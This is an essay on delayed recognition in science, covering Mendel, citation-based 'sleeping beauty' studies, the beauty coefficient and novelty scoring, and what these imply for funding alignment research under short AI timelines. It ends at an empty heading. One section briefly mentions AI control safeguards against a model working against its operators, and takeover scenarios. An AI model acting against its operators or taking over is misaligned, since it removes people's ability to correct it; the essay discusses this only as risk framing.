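# Delayed recognition of high-impact research and short AI timelines

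## Late recognition, staged funding and AI timelines

Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is the standard example of delayed recognition, in which research draws little notice for years and later becomes influential. Mendel, a monk and teacher in Brno, spent years crossing pea plants and found that parents pass on discrete units of heredity, now called genes. He presented his results to a local society of naturalists in 1865 and published them in its proceedings in 1866. Several publications mentioned the paper over the next 34 years, according to *Johann Gregor Mendel: paragon of experimental science*, but nobody grasped its main point. Mendel died in 1884. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich Tschermak, reported the same results from their own experiments and said they had read Mendel only afterwards.

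Delayed recognition is a problem for funders who have to decide early which research projects to keep funding. It may be worse in AI safety research, where a good idea that arrives too late could be worth very little.

### Two kinds of delay

Researchers can be slow to see that a result matters, or they can see it at once but have no way to use it. Two cases from *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2* (Garfield, 1990) show the difference. The essay is part of a series by Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, a database that records which papers cite which.

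In 1948 the pharmacologist Raymond Ahlquist proposed that adrenaline acts on the body through distinct types of receptor. One journal rejected the paper, it lost an award competition, and by Ahlquist's account it reached print only because he was friends with an eminent physiologist. Pharmacologists then ignored it for years because it did not fit the ideas about adrenaline they had developed since 1890. A recognition delay like this one is the time from publication until others see that the work matters.

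Thomas Anderson's 1951 paper described a way to dry specimens so they keep their three-dimensional shape under an electron microscope. Anderson had shown the resulting pictures at meetings in the United States and Europe, and he recalled that everyone knew about the method. Few people adopted it until scanning electron microscopes became practical in the 1960s. This is a maturation delay, which is the time from publication until an idea can be put to use, whether or not anyone saw its value earlier.

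The recognition delay and the maturation delay both start at publication, so an idea cannot take effect until the longer one has passed. A funder who cuts the recognition delay from ten years to two gains nothing directly if maturation takes fifteen. The funder may still gain indirectly, since early recognition can attract people whose work shortens the maturation delay.

Money and attention shorten a recognition delay fairly easily. A funder can pay someone to read outside their own field or to repeat an experiment. *Johann Gregor Mendel: Born to be a scientist?* reprints a letter in which Mendel explained that he had given his lecture to prompt control experiments, and that as far as he knew nobody had repeated his experiments.

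Maturation delays are harder to shorten with money, because the missing piece often comes from a field the funder has no reason to support. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) gives the example of green fluorescent protein, which Osamu Shimomura's group first reported from a jellyfish in 1962. Over the next 19 summers, collectors caught about 85,000 jellyfish so the group could purify and describe the protein. Shimomura later said he had known of no use for it. It became useful after biologists cloned its gene in 1992 and Martin Chalfie put the gene into bacteria and worms as a visible marker. More money for jellyfish research would probably not have brought this use forward by much.

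### Why recognition comes late

The best-known explanation for cases like Mendel's comes from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent's 1972 article *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*. Stent proposed that a discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical (generally accepted) knowledge. He wanted a test other than whether the discovery had gone unused, since otherwise calling it "ahead of its time" would explain nothing.

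His main case was Oswald Avery's 1944 experiment, which identified DNA as the substance that transfers a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Geneticists knew of the result and discussed it. But most chemists pictured DNA as a chain of four units repeating in a fixed order, which could no more carry information than starch could. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between organisms. After Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found in 1952 that a virus passes mainly DNA, and little protein, into the bacterium it infects, biologists accepted DNA as the genetic material almost immediately.

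Stent read Mendel's case the same way. Nothing in the anatomy or physiology of the 1860s corresponded to discrete hereditary units, and biologists were not used to statistical argument. By 1900 they knew about chromosomes and how cells divide them, and statistics had become common in biology.

Stent's account of Avery is open to dispute. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), a study of the research on delayed recognition, notes that Wyatt argued in 1975 that the obstacles were purely technical. At least one person also built on Avery's result quickly. Joshua Lederberg, then a student at Columbia, read the paper soon after it appeared, and it sharpened his interest in whether bacteria exchange genes. In 1946 he and Edward Tatum showed that they do. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986), his later account with the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, reports that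 he had little enthusiasm for classical genetics and had spent much of his time on chemistry and cell biology. So a result can be premature for most of a field and still be usable by someone with an unusual background.

A funder would like to know whether anyone can identify a premature discovery at the time, and Stent thought it was possible. His contemporary example was a set of reports that an untrained animal acquires a memory when injected with tissue extract from a trained one. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check the claim, because it fit no accepted view of the brain. But other laboratories had trouble repeating the experiments, and Stent conceded that the results might not be true. His criterion picks out claims that have no connection to accepted knowledge, and many such claims are presumably wrong. Zuckerman and Lederberg held that people can recognize prematurity only in hindsight,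 which seems closer to the funder's actual position.

It also isn't obvious that scientists should behave differently. Between 1914 and 1916, Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases adhere to solids. Chemists rejected it despite his strong experimental evidence, and rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Polanyi nonetheless defended the way they had treated him. He argued that science needs a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts the accepted view, even though the presumption will sometimes be mistaken.

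Recognition may also be delayed because scientists resist a result that contradicts prevailing doctrine, as they did with Ahlquist's, or discount it because of who wrote it. Mir and Ausloos summarize a 1970 study by the sociologist Stephen Cole, which found that a paper's quality determines its reception but that the author's reputation also has an effect.

Sometimes recognition comes late because the instruments needed to test a finding do not exist yet. In 1911 the pathologist Peyton Rous reported that a filtered extract from a chicken's tumor gave cancer to a healthy chicken. The cause was a virus, which Rous could not isolate. Biologists recognized the importance of his finding only after 1951, when researchers isolated a virus that causes leukemia in mice. Missing instruments can also delay the test of a famous paper's claim. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 argument that quantum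 mechanics is incomplete set off a long debate with Niels Bohr and made a newspaper headline, but physicists had no conclusive way to test it until laser experiments in the early 1980s.

A paper can also appear where the right readers will not see it. Garfield's essay describes a case close to a natural experiment. In 1946, Otto Bessey, Oliver Lowry and M. J. Brock published a method for measuring an enzyme in blood, after finding out that two Japanese chemists had already used the same reagent for the same purpose. The American paper became a classic, while the Japanese papers, written in German and published in journals with smaller circulations, remained obscure. Lowry's group had also simplified the procedure, so the choice of journal doesn't fully explain the difference.

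Historians have offered most of these explanations for Mendel too. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* lists the small circulation of his paper, his election as abbot, after which he did little research, and botanists' failure to see what he had shown. It also mentions the theory that Darwin's *Origin of Species* crowded him out, which other historians strongly dispute. We can't tell from a single case which of these causes mattered. Some historians also question whether the 1866 paper meant the same thing to its first readers as to readers in 1900. In the 1860s it looked like ordinary work on plant hybrids, and inheritance became an urgent problem in the theory of evolution only later.

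### Staged funding

A funder may believe that a few projects, the outliers, will account for most of the eventual value of everything it supports, but be unable to tell beforehand which projects those are. Staged funding is a natural response. The funder makes many small first grants, reviews the results after a set period, and concentrates later money, called follow-on funding, on the projects that look successful. This limits the money lost on failures and gives successful projects the resources to grow.

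The method works well for projects like Lederberg and Tatum's experiment. Tatum had several other projects under way and could spare a little time and money for a long shot. Lederberg was a medical student with no thesis to finish, so a negative result would have done him little harm. He arrived in Tatum's laboratory at Yale in March 1946, and by early May they had observed bacteria recombining their genes, a result that would have shown up in almost any review.

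Mendel would have been a harder case. *The dominant findings of a recessive man*, an essay on his career, asks who would have financed a scientist with two publications and zero citations. Zero is too low, because his work received scattered mentions before 1900, but the question is fair. A committee meeting in 1869 would have found a three-year-old paper whose experiments nobody had tried to repeat, and its author was by then busy running a monastery.

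So staged funding depends on the outliers being visible by the time of the review. If one project in a hundred holds most of the value but looks unpromising at that point, the funder can judge the other ninety-nine perfectly and still miss most of the value.

The outcome of a staged review depends largely on what the reviewers look at. Microscopists would have told a reviewer that Anderson's drying method gave beautiful pictures, but a reviewer who counted its users would have found very few. Ahlquist's receptor theory would have failed both tests. Expert judgment can therefore keep an idea with a long maturation delay funded if the experts already see its value and the funder is willing to pay for something without users. It helps much less when the experts reject the idea.

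A mistaken review does not destroy the work. Mendel's paper was still there in 1900 for Correns to find and credit. In most of science, missing an outlier means losing years, and sometimes a career. But if the work has a deadline, recognition may come too late for it to be useful.

### Alignment research, AI timelines and the cut-off date

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Some of them work on current systems. Interpretability researchers study the internal computations of trained models, and AI control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its operators. Agent foundations is a more abstract branch of alignment, consisting of mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, reasoning and agency are, mostly independent of current AI systems. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*,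 Vladimir Nesov (2025) gives agent foundations as an example of research that human effort alone may not make practical for decades, and contrasts it with interpretability and control, which could plausibly become useful soon.

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated level, such as automating AI research. Forecasters choose different levels, which makes their dates hard to compare. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord deliberately uses a loose threshold, the point at which AI can cause civilization-scale changes, such as taking over if its goals are wrong or doubling the rate of technological progress. One commenter objected that these milestones are vague and could come years apart. Ord agreed, but replied that he forecasts to learn the deadline for solving alignment. A precise milestone, such as the automation of nearly all remote jobs, would also require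 a forecast of how that milestone relates to the deadline.

The deadline can come before the milestone. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* describes a "point of no return", the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to do so significantly. In one of his scenarios, a developer has a superhuman system that it has not released, nobody knows how to align it, and competitors will soon build their own. No AI has taken control, but too little time remains to change the outcome. The cut-off date is a narrower version of this point, after which a new alignment idea can no longer affect how the most consequential AI systems are built. It falls some time before those systems are finished, because developers need time to implement and test a method. A single date is a simplification. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over several years,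 in which case an idea loses value gradually the later it arrives.

A cut-off date affects slow ideas more than fast ones. Suppose two ideas are published on the same day, one ready for use in two years and the other in twenty. Any cut-off that comes too early for the fast idea also comes too early for the slow one, but not the other way round. If C is the time from publication to the cut-off, and D the time from publication to first use, the chance that an idea arrives in time is P(C > D), which cannot rise as D grows. Moving a known cut-off from thirty years after publication to ten would exclude the slow idea but not the fast one.

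A funder who expects short AI timelines may still have reason to support slow work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each timeline from a strategy's expected impact if that timeline proves correct, and a slow project could do enough good under long timelines to justify its cost. A commenter on Ord's essay took the opposite view, arguing in part that work aimed at short timelines remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to an early arrival. The claim about transfer is empirical, and the commenter offered it as an expectation.

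### What citations measure

Researchers who want more than anecdotes about delayed recognition usually start with citations, because they are dated and easy to count. They look for "sleeping beauties", Anthony van Raan's 2004 term for papers that receive few citations for a long time before their citations rise steeply.

However, a paper's citations may not reflect how widely its ideas are used. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal components analysis, a method of summarizing large datasets in a few variables, looks like a sleeping beauty that went unnoticed for a century. Its citations rose steeply around 2002, but by then basic statistics courses already taught the method. Ronald Fisher's 1922 paper on his exact test shows a similar citation curve, though analysts used the test routinely throughout the twentieth century. Citations can also overstate recognition, since the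 authors who mentioned Mendel before 1900 had not understood him.

Databases also introduce errors, especially for work outside peer-reviewed journals. Garfield published most of his essays on delayed recognition in a magazine that he owned and edited. When Mir and Ausloos looked up his 1980 essay on the subject, Scopus listed 45 citations, Web of Science 93 and Google Scholar 205. They also cite an earlier finding that Web of Science had taken the citations to 52 pieces from that year's magazine and credited them all to one editorial about a new office building.

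Much alignment research appears on internet forums and in reports that AI companies publish themselves. The essays by Nesov, Ord and Kokotajlo, for example, are all forum posts. Readers respond to such posts with comments and links, which journal indexes were not designed to count, and a company can adopt a method without citing anyone. A low citation count is therefore weak evidence that the field has overlooked an alignment idea. The date a developer first used the idea, if recorded, is better evidence of whether it was overlooked.

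Citation data have not settled how seriously to take delayed recognition, even for ordinary journal science. Garfield collected cases of it for more than two decades, but in 2004 he and Glänzel listed claims about it among the myths about the flaws of citation analysis.

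## How many important papers are recognized late

The most direct way to count cases of delayed recognition is to take every paper from one year and follow its citations for decades. *Better Late Than Never* (Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, 2003) did this for the roughly 450,000 papers in the 1980 volume of the Science Citation Index, using citations through 2000. Evaluators often judge research over a short citation window, counting citations only for the first few years after publication. Critics had objected that this often misses important work, but nobody had checked systematically.

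### The papers of 1980

Of the papers that received any citation in those 21 years, 76% had their first by the end of 1982. Papers first cited four years after publication received, on average, 17% as many citations as papers first cited in the year they appeared. For papers first cited after eleven years, the figure was 5%. Papers with a late first citation had fewer years left to collect more, but this explains only part of the gap, since adjusting for it raised the eleven-year figure only to 11%.

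Glänzel and colleagues then searched for exceptions, using two definitions of early neglect and two of later success. They included the stricter definition of success because the average paper in some journals collected about 100 citations over the period, so 100 citations was not unusual there.

| Early neglect | At least 100 later citations | At least 50 citations and 10 times the journal's average |
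| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1 citation in the first 3 years | 77 papers | 60 papers |
| At most 2 citations in the first 5 years | 29 papers | 16 papers |

In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) argue that delayed recognition is a rare exception and that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Their main evidence is that 60 of 450,000 papers, or 1.3 per 10,000, were recognized late. They describe the early neglect as lasting five years, but the 60 papers come from the three-year definition. The five-year definition gives 16 papers, or about 0.4 per 10,000.

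Glänzel and colleagues also looked individually at 15 of the 60 papers. Most had introduced something that other researchers later used. One proposed a formula for how soil holds water, which became standard in hydrology. It had no citations by the end of 1982 and 1,151 by the end of 2000. Another introduced the fractional Fourier transform, a generalization of a basic tool in signal processing, and nobody but its author cited it until 1988. A third explained the yellow light that gallium nitride emits, and became popular when research on that material grew rapidly in the early 1990s.

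One of the 15 papers was not recognized late. It proposed statistical measures for psychologists, and papers in social science journals had cited it often since 1981, but the Science Citation Index did not cover those journals.

Most of the authors had other well-cited papers from the 1980s, and nearly all of those papers gathered citations at a normal speed. A funder who judged researchers on all their papers would probably have kept supporting many of them, even without noticing the paper that later mattered most. The fractional Fourier transform paper was its author's only notable publication of that decade, so a funder would have had a harder time spotting that researcher.

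### The share among highly cited papers

A funder looking for outliers needs to know what share of important papers looked unimportant at the start. The figure of 1.3 per 10,000 is little help because it divides the papers recognized late by all papers, most of which never become important. If only 600 papers from 1980 had become highly cited, 60 late ones would be a tenth of them, but the rate per 10,000 would be the same.

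Data on the following year's papers allow a rough estimate. The physicist Redner, in *How Popular is Your Paper*, examined 783,339 papers from 1981 and their citations up to June 1997. He found 2,103 papers with more than 200 citations, and the paper ranked 12,000th had about 85. The number with at least 100 citations must lie between 2,103 and 12,000. In this range the citation count falls roughly in proportion to the rank raised to the power −0.48, which puts the number at about 8,500. (The same curve implies about 2,000 papers with more than 200 citations, close to Redner's actual count.)

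If 1980 was similar, the 77 late papers were about 0.9% of the papers that reached 100 citations, and the 29 papers under the five-year definition were about 0.3%. But the two sets of papers don't match well. Redner's is much larger, and 47% of it had no citations, compared with 21.5% of the 1980 papers, so many of the extra items were probably of a kind that nobody cites. If highly cited papers were instead equally common in both sets, the 1980 volume would have contained only about 4,900 of them, and the shares would rise to 1.6% and 0.6%. Redner also counted citations for about four years less. With more time, more papers would have reached 100, which would lower the shares.

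Under the three-year definition, probably around one in a hundred highly cited papers is recognized late. That is about fifty times the share among all papers.

The share also probably underestimates how many important papers a funder would overlook. The definition counts a paper as neglected only if it has at most one citation after three years. A paper with five citations would not qualify, yet few reviewers would pick it out as a future outlier. The share may also vary with the kind of work, and very novel papers may receive fewer citations than average in their first few years.

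Garfield had already made a similar count in 1990. He took the 750 most-cited papers in the index for 1945 to 1988, each with more than 1,300 citations, and looked for those with ten or fewer citations a year at age 10 and at least ten times as many at age 20. About 20 fit, or 2.7%. The share among eligible papers must have been higher, because papers published after 1968 had not reached age 20 and could not have qualified. But a paper with ten citations a year is hardly obscure, and Ahlquist's receptor paper averaged eight a year in its first decade.

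Garfield's 1990 count is therefore compatible with his later skepticism. Papers recognized late can be a few percent of the most-cited work and also a tiny fraction of everything scientists publish. He mostly changed his mind about which of these facts was important. By 2004 he was defending citation analysis as a way to evaluate scientists, and for that purpose it is reasonable to look at the share of all papers that are recognized late.

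A paper's importance can take a long time to become clear, even if researchers notice the paper early. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* reports that, in the journals of the American Physical Society, the average citation to a paper with more than 100 citations came 11.7 years after publication. For the 11 papers with more than 1,000 citations, the average was 18.9 years. Many of these papers may have started well, but a reviewer who looked at them after five years would have seen only a small part of their eventual citations.

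### The odds that a neglected paper recovers

A funder might respond by continuing to support work that nobody has noticed yet. Whether this makes sense depends on a different probability, the chance that a neglected paper later becomes important.

Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched about 20 million articles published since 1980. He counted an article as a sleeping beauty if it averaged at most two citations a year for 5 to 10 years and then received at least 21 citations over the next four years. He called the sleep "deep" if the average was at most one citation a year. Among about a million articles published in 1988, he found 48 that had slept deeply for ten years and 311 that had slept less deeply for the same period. Across the various thresholds, he estimated 100 to 1,000 sleeping beauties a year, or 0.01% to 0.1% of all articles.

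These numbers depend heavily on where the thresholds are set. Van Raan fitted an equation in which the number of sleeping beauties falls as the 2.7th power of the length of the sleep and the 6.6th power of the number of citations after awakening. If all else is equal, doubling the required sleep cuts the number by a factor of about 6.5, and doubling the required citations after awakening cuts it by a factor of almost 100. Most of van Raan's sleeping beauties therefore became only moderately successful.

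His most extreme case was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a proposed symmetry between kinds of particles. Excluding self-citations, the paper received no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski found the same phenomenon while working on string theory. A colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara. Without that coincidence, Polchinski's result might have become famous while Romans's paper remained overlooked.

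Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, found 1,035,533 physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year for their first ten years. Of these, 389, or about one in 2,700, averaged at least five citations a year over the next ten. Only 41 reached an average of ten a year, 7 reached twenty, and none reached fifty.

Funding all neglected work in the hope of catching the late successes would therefore be a very poor bet, at least if citations were the only information available, because citations can't separate the 389 papers from the million others. Other obvious signals may not help much either. Van Raan's 389 papers came from roughly the same countries as physics papers in general. Well-known universities appeared often, with 11 papers from MIT and 8 from Cambridge, so looking for late successes at obscure institutions would not have worked. Most of the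 papers had one to three authors, but so do many ordinary papers.

### The beauty coefficient

All of these counts depend on the researchers' choice of thresholds. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) responded in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* with a measure that has no thresholds, the beauty coefficient B, which they calculated for 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences. Their citation data covered more than a century, which let them find papers whose recognition took far longer than the 21 years available to Glänzel and colleagues.

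To calculate B, draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its publication year to its citations in its best year. Then, for each year up to the peak, measure how far the actual number of citations falls below the line, and divide the gap by the number of citations that year. If c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication, and m is the peak year, the line is

ℓ(t) = c(0) + [c(m) − c(0)] × t / m

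and the beauty coefficient is

B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max{1, c(t)}, summed from t = 0 to t = m.

The max{1, c(t)} term avoids dividing by zero in years without citations. B is zero for a paper whose citations grow linearly or peak in its first year. It is negative for a paper whose citations rise quickly and then level off toward their peak.

For example, suppose a paper receives no citations in its publication year and peaks at 20 citations in year 10. The line then passes through 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 in years 1 to 9. If the paper receives one citation in each of those years, the gaps are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 17. Each gap is divided by one, so B is their sum, 81. If the paper instead receives four citations in each of those years, the gaps run from −2 to 14 and add up to 54, and dividing by four gives a B of 13.5. A few more early citations therefore reduce B a lot, even when the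 peak is the same size and in the same year.

The awakening is the year when the paper's citations begin to rise steeply. Ke and colleagues define it as the year when the citation curve is farthest from the line. In the example, it is year 9, just before the jump to 20.

B also depends heavily on the height of the peak. If the example paper with one citation a year had peaked at 200 instead of 20, its B would be 891 instead of 81, with the same early neglect. This matters when comparing papers from different periods, because the number of papers that could cite an old one keeps growing. The database that van Raan used in 2004 added about 657,000 publications in 1980 and more than a million in 2000. A paper that peaks in 2005 can reach a height that was hardly possible in 1950. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between papers of different ages or fields may be unreliable.

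They plotted B for all 22 million papers and found a continuous distribution with a long tail and no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. They concluded that sleeping beauties are not exceptional. This conclusion and Glänzel and Garfield's claim are mostly about different things. A continuous distribution has no natural cutoff for sleeping beauties, but it can still have few papers far out in the tail. Van Raan had also described a continuous range while calling sleeping beauties rare.

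A paper needed a B of about 33 to be in the top 1%. The example paper, with a B of 81, would be in that group even though it received only 20 citations in its best year. The top 1,000 papers, fewer than one in 20,000, had a B of about 318 or higher.

### Late citations by chance

If papers can rise late by luck, a late rise does not prove that early readers missed anything. Ke and colleagues tested two simple versions of this idea on physics papers. They first reshuffled the citations at random, which kept each paper's total but changed when its citations arrived, and they allowed no paper to cite a later one. The highest B in the reshuffled data was 30, while one actual physics paper, from 1951, had a B of 1,722.

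They also simulated preferential attachment, in which papers with more citations are more likely to get new ones. This is a standard explanation for why a few papers collect so many citations. The simulation also produced much smaller values of B than those in the real data, because older papers get a head start that newer papers with few citations rarely overcome.

Neither test rules out every kind of luck. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *A mathematical theory of citing* proposes a model in which scientists cite a few random papers from the previous year and copy the rest of their references from those papers' reference lists. About a tenth of references go to the randomly chosen papers, so each citation in one year leads on average to about 0.9 copied citations in the next. Because scientists copy only from recent papers, the number of times a paper is copied depends on how many citations it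 received last year, not on its total. A paper with few citations can therefore become highly cited through a lucky run of copying.

Simkin and Roychowdhury illustrate this with two citation histories from the same simulation. Before revealing their source, they present one as the history of an ordinary paper that followed a trend, and the other as that of a premature discovery that other scientists failed to appreciate for ten years.

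The trick works because the story of the premature discovery is easy to believe. But the simulation shows only that chance can produce a sleeping beauty, not how many of the real ones it produced. The simulated paper also waited only about a decade. In the basic model, an older paper that nobody cited last year can never be cited again, because there is no recent reference to copy. Copying therefore can't easily explain why Romans's paper was cited after ten years without outside citations, since someone had to remember it.

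Simkin and Roychowdhury found that pure chance did not fit citation data well, so they had to give papers different levels of "fitness", the probability that a scientist who considers citing a paper will do so. Both luck and differences between papers probably play a part. Luck seems most plausible as an explanation for the moderate sleeping beauties, which make up most of van Raan's counts. If luck does explain them, some of them had no special merit that a reviewer could have found, and other papers just as good never took off.

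### Neglected ideas and uncited papers

The papers with the highest B are the least likely to be products of chance. Ke and colleagues list the top 15.

| Paper | Published | Awakening | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freundlich, adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Patterson, the Scherrer formula for particle size | 1939 | 2004 | 5,923 |
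| Cassie and Baxter, wetting of porous surfaces | 1944 | 2002 | 5,168 |
| Turkevich, Stevenson and Hillier, colloidal gold | 1951 | 1997 | 4,273 |
| Pearson, lines and planes of closest fit | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Stoney, tension in metallic films | 1909 | 1989 | 3,892 |
| Pickering, emulsions | 1907 | 1998 | 3,560 |
| Wenzel, wetting of solid surfaces by water | 1936 | 2003 | 2,962 |
| Wilson, probable inference and statistics | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
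| Langmuir, properties of solids | 1916 | 2003 | 2,671 |
| Møller and Plesset, many-electron systems | 1934 | 1982 | 2,584 |
| Pugh, elasticity and plasticity of metals | 1954 | 2005 | 2,573 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |
| Washburn, capillary flow | 1921 | 1995 | 2,184 |

All 15 papers took at least 46 years to be recognized, so a study that followed them for only their first 21 years would have missed every one. Glänzel and colleagues' count is in this sense a lower limit, since some of their 1980 papers may have gained recognition after 2000.

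But these do not look like forgotten discoveries, because 13 of the 15 awakenings fall between 1994 and 2007. Unrelated papers published over half a century would be unlikely to become widely cited at almost the same time. The growth of the literature probably explains part of this clustering, along with the rise of research on nanomaterials and surfaces, to which many of these papers are relevant. For example, Hummers and Offeman's method makes graphite oxide, which researchers use as a starting material for graphene, and graphene research grew rapidly only after physicists isolated the material in 2004. Chemists in the 1960s had much less reason to want graphite oxide, and it's hard to see how a funder could have changed that.

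Other papers on the list describe ideas that scientists already knew well. Irving Langmuir won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1932 for his work on surfaces, 71 years before the awakening of his 1916 paper. Patterson's paper is about a formula already named after another scientist. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's argument was famous from the start.

Pearson's paper on principal components has the longest delay on the list, 101 years, but the method was standard well before 2002. Harold Hotelling developed it further in 1933 and gave principal components their name, and Ian Jolliffe published a textbook on them in 1986. People who used the method in those decades could cite Hotelling or a textbook instead of Pearson, or cite nobody. The method spread slowly at first, partly because the calculations were laborious before computers. So the delay before wide use was decades long, and it was mostly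 a maturation delay.

Garfield's idea for an index of scientific citations was also in use long before citations to his paper rose. Ke and colleagues use the paper, published in 1955, as a model case of a sleeping beauty that was little cited until about 2000. By then his Science Citation Index had been running for more than three decades. The paper became popular because of a debate over the journal impact factor, a measure of how often papers in a journal are cited, and "impact factor" became the most noticeable new term in the titles of papers citing it. A reviewer in 1970 who judged the proposal by its citations would have called it a failure, even though libraries were buying the index.

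The opposite error can occur when an idea becomes so familiar that nobody cites its source, so citation counts don't reflect its success. Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that hardly anyone who uses Euler's gamma function cites Euler's original paper.

Some late citations do reflect a use that nobody had foreseen. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of a conflict that split a small group, including a map of who was friends with whom. It attracted little attention for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used the map to test their method for finding communities in networks, and it became a standard benchmark. That field barely existed in 1977, so reviewers of the original study could not have judged it by its value for testing such methods.

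Like Zachary's paper, most of the top sleeping beauties were cited mainly from outside their own fields. Ke and colleagues found that for about 80% of the top 1,000, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields. Papers with lower B had much smaller shares of such citations. Reviewers who know only the field in which a project began may therefore struggle to foresee its later value. The measure is rough because it assigns fields by journal. A physics paper that becomes useful in materials science counts as crossing a boundary even if the researchers involved work in the same building.

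### Delays in practical use

Citations can rise long after an idea is in use, so it would help to look at practical applications directly. Van Raan found that 53% of his 389 physics sleeping beauties had appeared in journals in at least one applied field, such as applied physics or biophysics. In his first results for chemistry, about 70% were application-oriented. He suggested that many sleeping beauties may also be sleeping innovations, meaning useful technology that nobody has developed yet.

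One of his examples is a 1994 paper by Takeda and Shiraishi of the telephone company NTT, who calculated the properties of flat, honeycomb-shaped sheets of silicon atoms. Hardly anyone cited the paper for almost 15 years, and then its citations rose sharply as graphene researchers became interested in similar materials. Evidently, an application-oriented paper from a large company can go unnoticed for as long as an abstract one from a university.

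It is less clear that sleeping beauties are more practical than other papers. Van Raan defined physics broadly enough to include materials science and meteorology, which means many ordinary physics papers would also fall into an applied field. A paper can also appear in an applied journal without anyone applying its result.

Citations in patents are closer to a measure of actual use than citations in other papers. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, matched about 919,000 biomedical papers with the United States patents that cite them. He found little overlap between the papers that other scientists recognized late and those that appeared late in patents, so a paper that scientists cite promptly can take decades to appear in patents, or the reverse. There was also little overlap between the papers most cited by other papers and those most cited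 by patents, and more than 6,000 papers had citations from patents but none from other papers.

For most papers, citations from patents came later than citations from scientists, with a median lag of six years. Some of that lag is time spent in the patent office rather than time spent developing an invention, because Ke dated each patent by its grant date rather than its application date. Patent examiners also add references, so a citation doesn't always mean that the inventor used the paper. Only about 4% of biomedical papers are cited in any patent, so this measure leaves out a great deal of useful research.

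The lack of overlap gives funders a reason to be careful with any citation-based estimate. The figure of about one in a hundred is the share of highly cited papers that scientists were late to cite heavily. The share could be quite different among the papers that mattered most to medicine or industry, and Ke's results suggest that many of the late papers in that group would not be the ones identified by scientists' citations.

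### Garfield's own paper

Garfield, who did the most to popularize delayed recognition, seems to have experienced it himself with the 1980 essay that introduced the term. Mir and Ausloos traced the essay's citations and found that other authors cited it only 10 times in its first 25 years. Garfield made 16 of the 21 citations it had received by 1990. Its citations began to rise in 2007, after van Raan's 2004 paper had revived the subject without citing the essay. It received 20 citations from 2007 to 2010 and 19 in 2018, its best year.

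Garfield's essay counts as a sleeping beauty under van Raan's thresholds, which exclude self-citations, but it fails Garfield's own 1990 test for delayed recognition, which includes them. His frequent references to the essay gave it too many early citations, and its citations then never grew fast enough.

The essay appeared in 1980, the same year as the papers that Glänzel and Garfield used to argue that delayed recognition is rare. Its citations began to rise seven years after their data ended, so it could not have changed their result.

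## What a funder misses by reviewing research after three years

Sleeping beauties are extreme cases, but a three-year review can also miss work that is only somewhat slow to gain citations, such as a paper with a respectable number at the review that is among the most cited in its field a decade later. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tested whether novel research is especially likely to start slowly. They counted citations through 2015 to about 660,000 articles from 2001, across every field in the Web of Science.

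### How to score novelty

Wang and colleagues assumed that new research mostly combines existing knowledge, and they used journals as a rough stand-in for bodies of knowledge. They classified a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. To avoid trivial combinations, they ignored the less-cited half of all journals and counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years.

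Some new pairs are more surprising than others. Two journals on neighboring subjects will often appear in reference lists alongside the same third journals, even if they have never appeared together. So for each journal, Wang and colleagues listed how often papers from 1998 to 2000 had cited it together with every other journal. They treated these lists as vectors and calculated the cosine between them, which is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. The novelty score adds up the differences over all the new pairs in a paper:

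Novelty = Σ [1 − cos(Jᵢ, Jⱼ)], summed over every new pair of journals i and j.

Their example is a 2001 paper from Peter Klein's group on valproic acid, a common drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Nobody knew how the drug worked. Klein's group found that it blocks an enzyme that helps switch genes off. The paper cites 42 journals, which makes 861 possible pairs, and nine of these were new. One was *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. The cosine between their lists was 0.12, so the pair added 0.88 to the paper's novelty score. The nine pairs added up to 6.89, which put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty. It also became one of the 1% most cited papers in its field, and it prompted many studies of valproic acid as a cancer drug.

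About 89% of papers have no new pairs and score zero. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but scored lower. Moderately novel papers typically have one new pair, and highly novel papers typically have seven.

The score misses some kinds of originality. A paper reporting a new instrument or an unexpected observation can change a field without having an unusual reference list. The score would also be hard to apply to alignment forum posts, which cite few journals.

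### The first fifteen years

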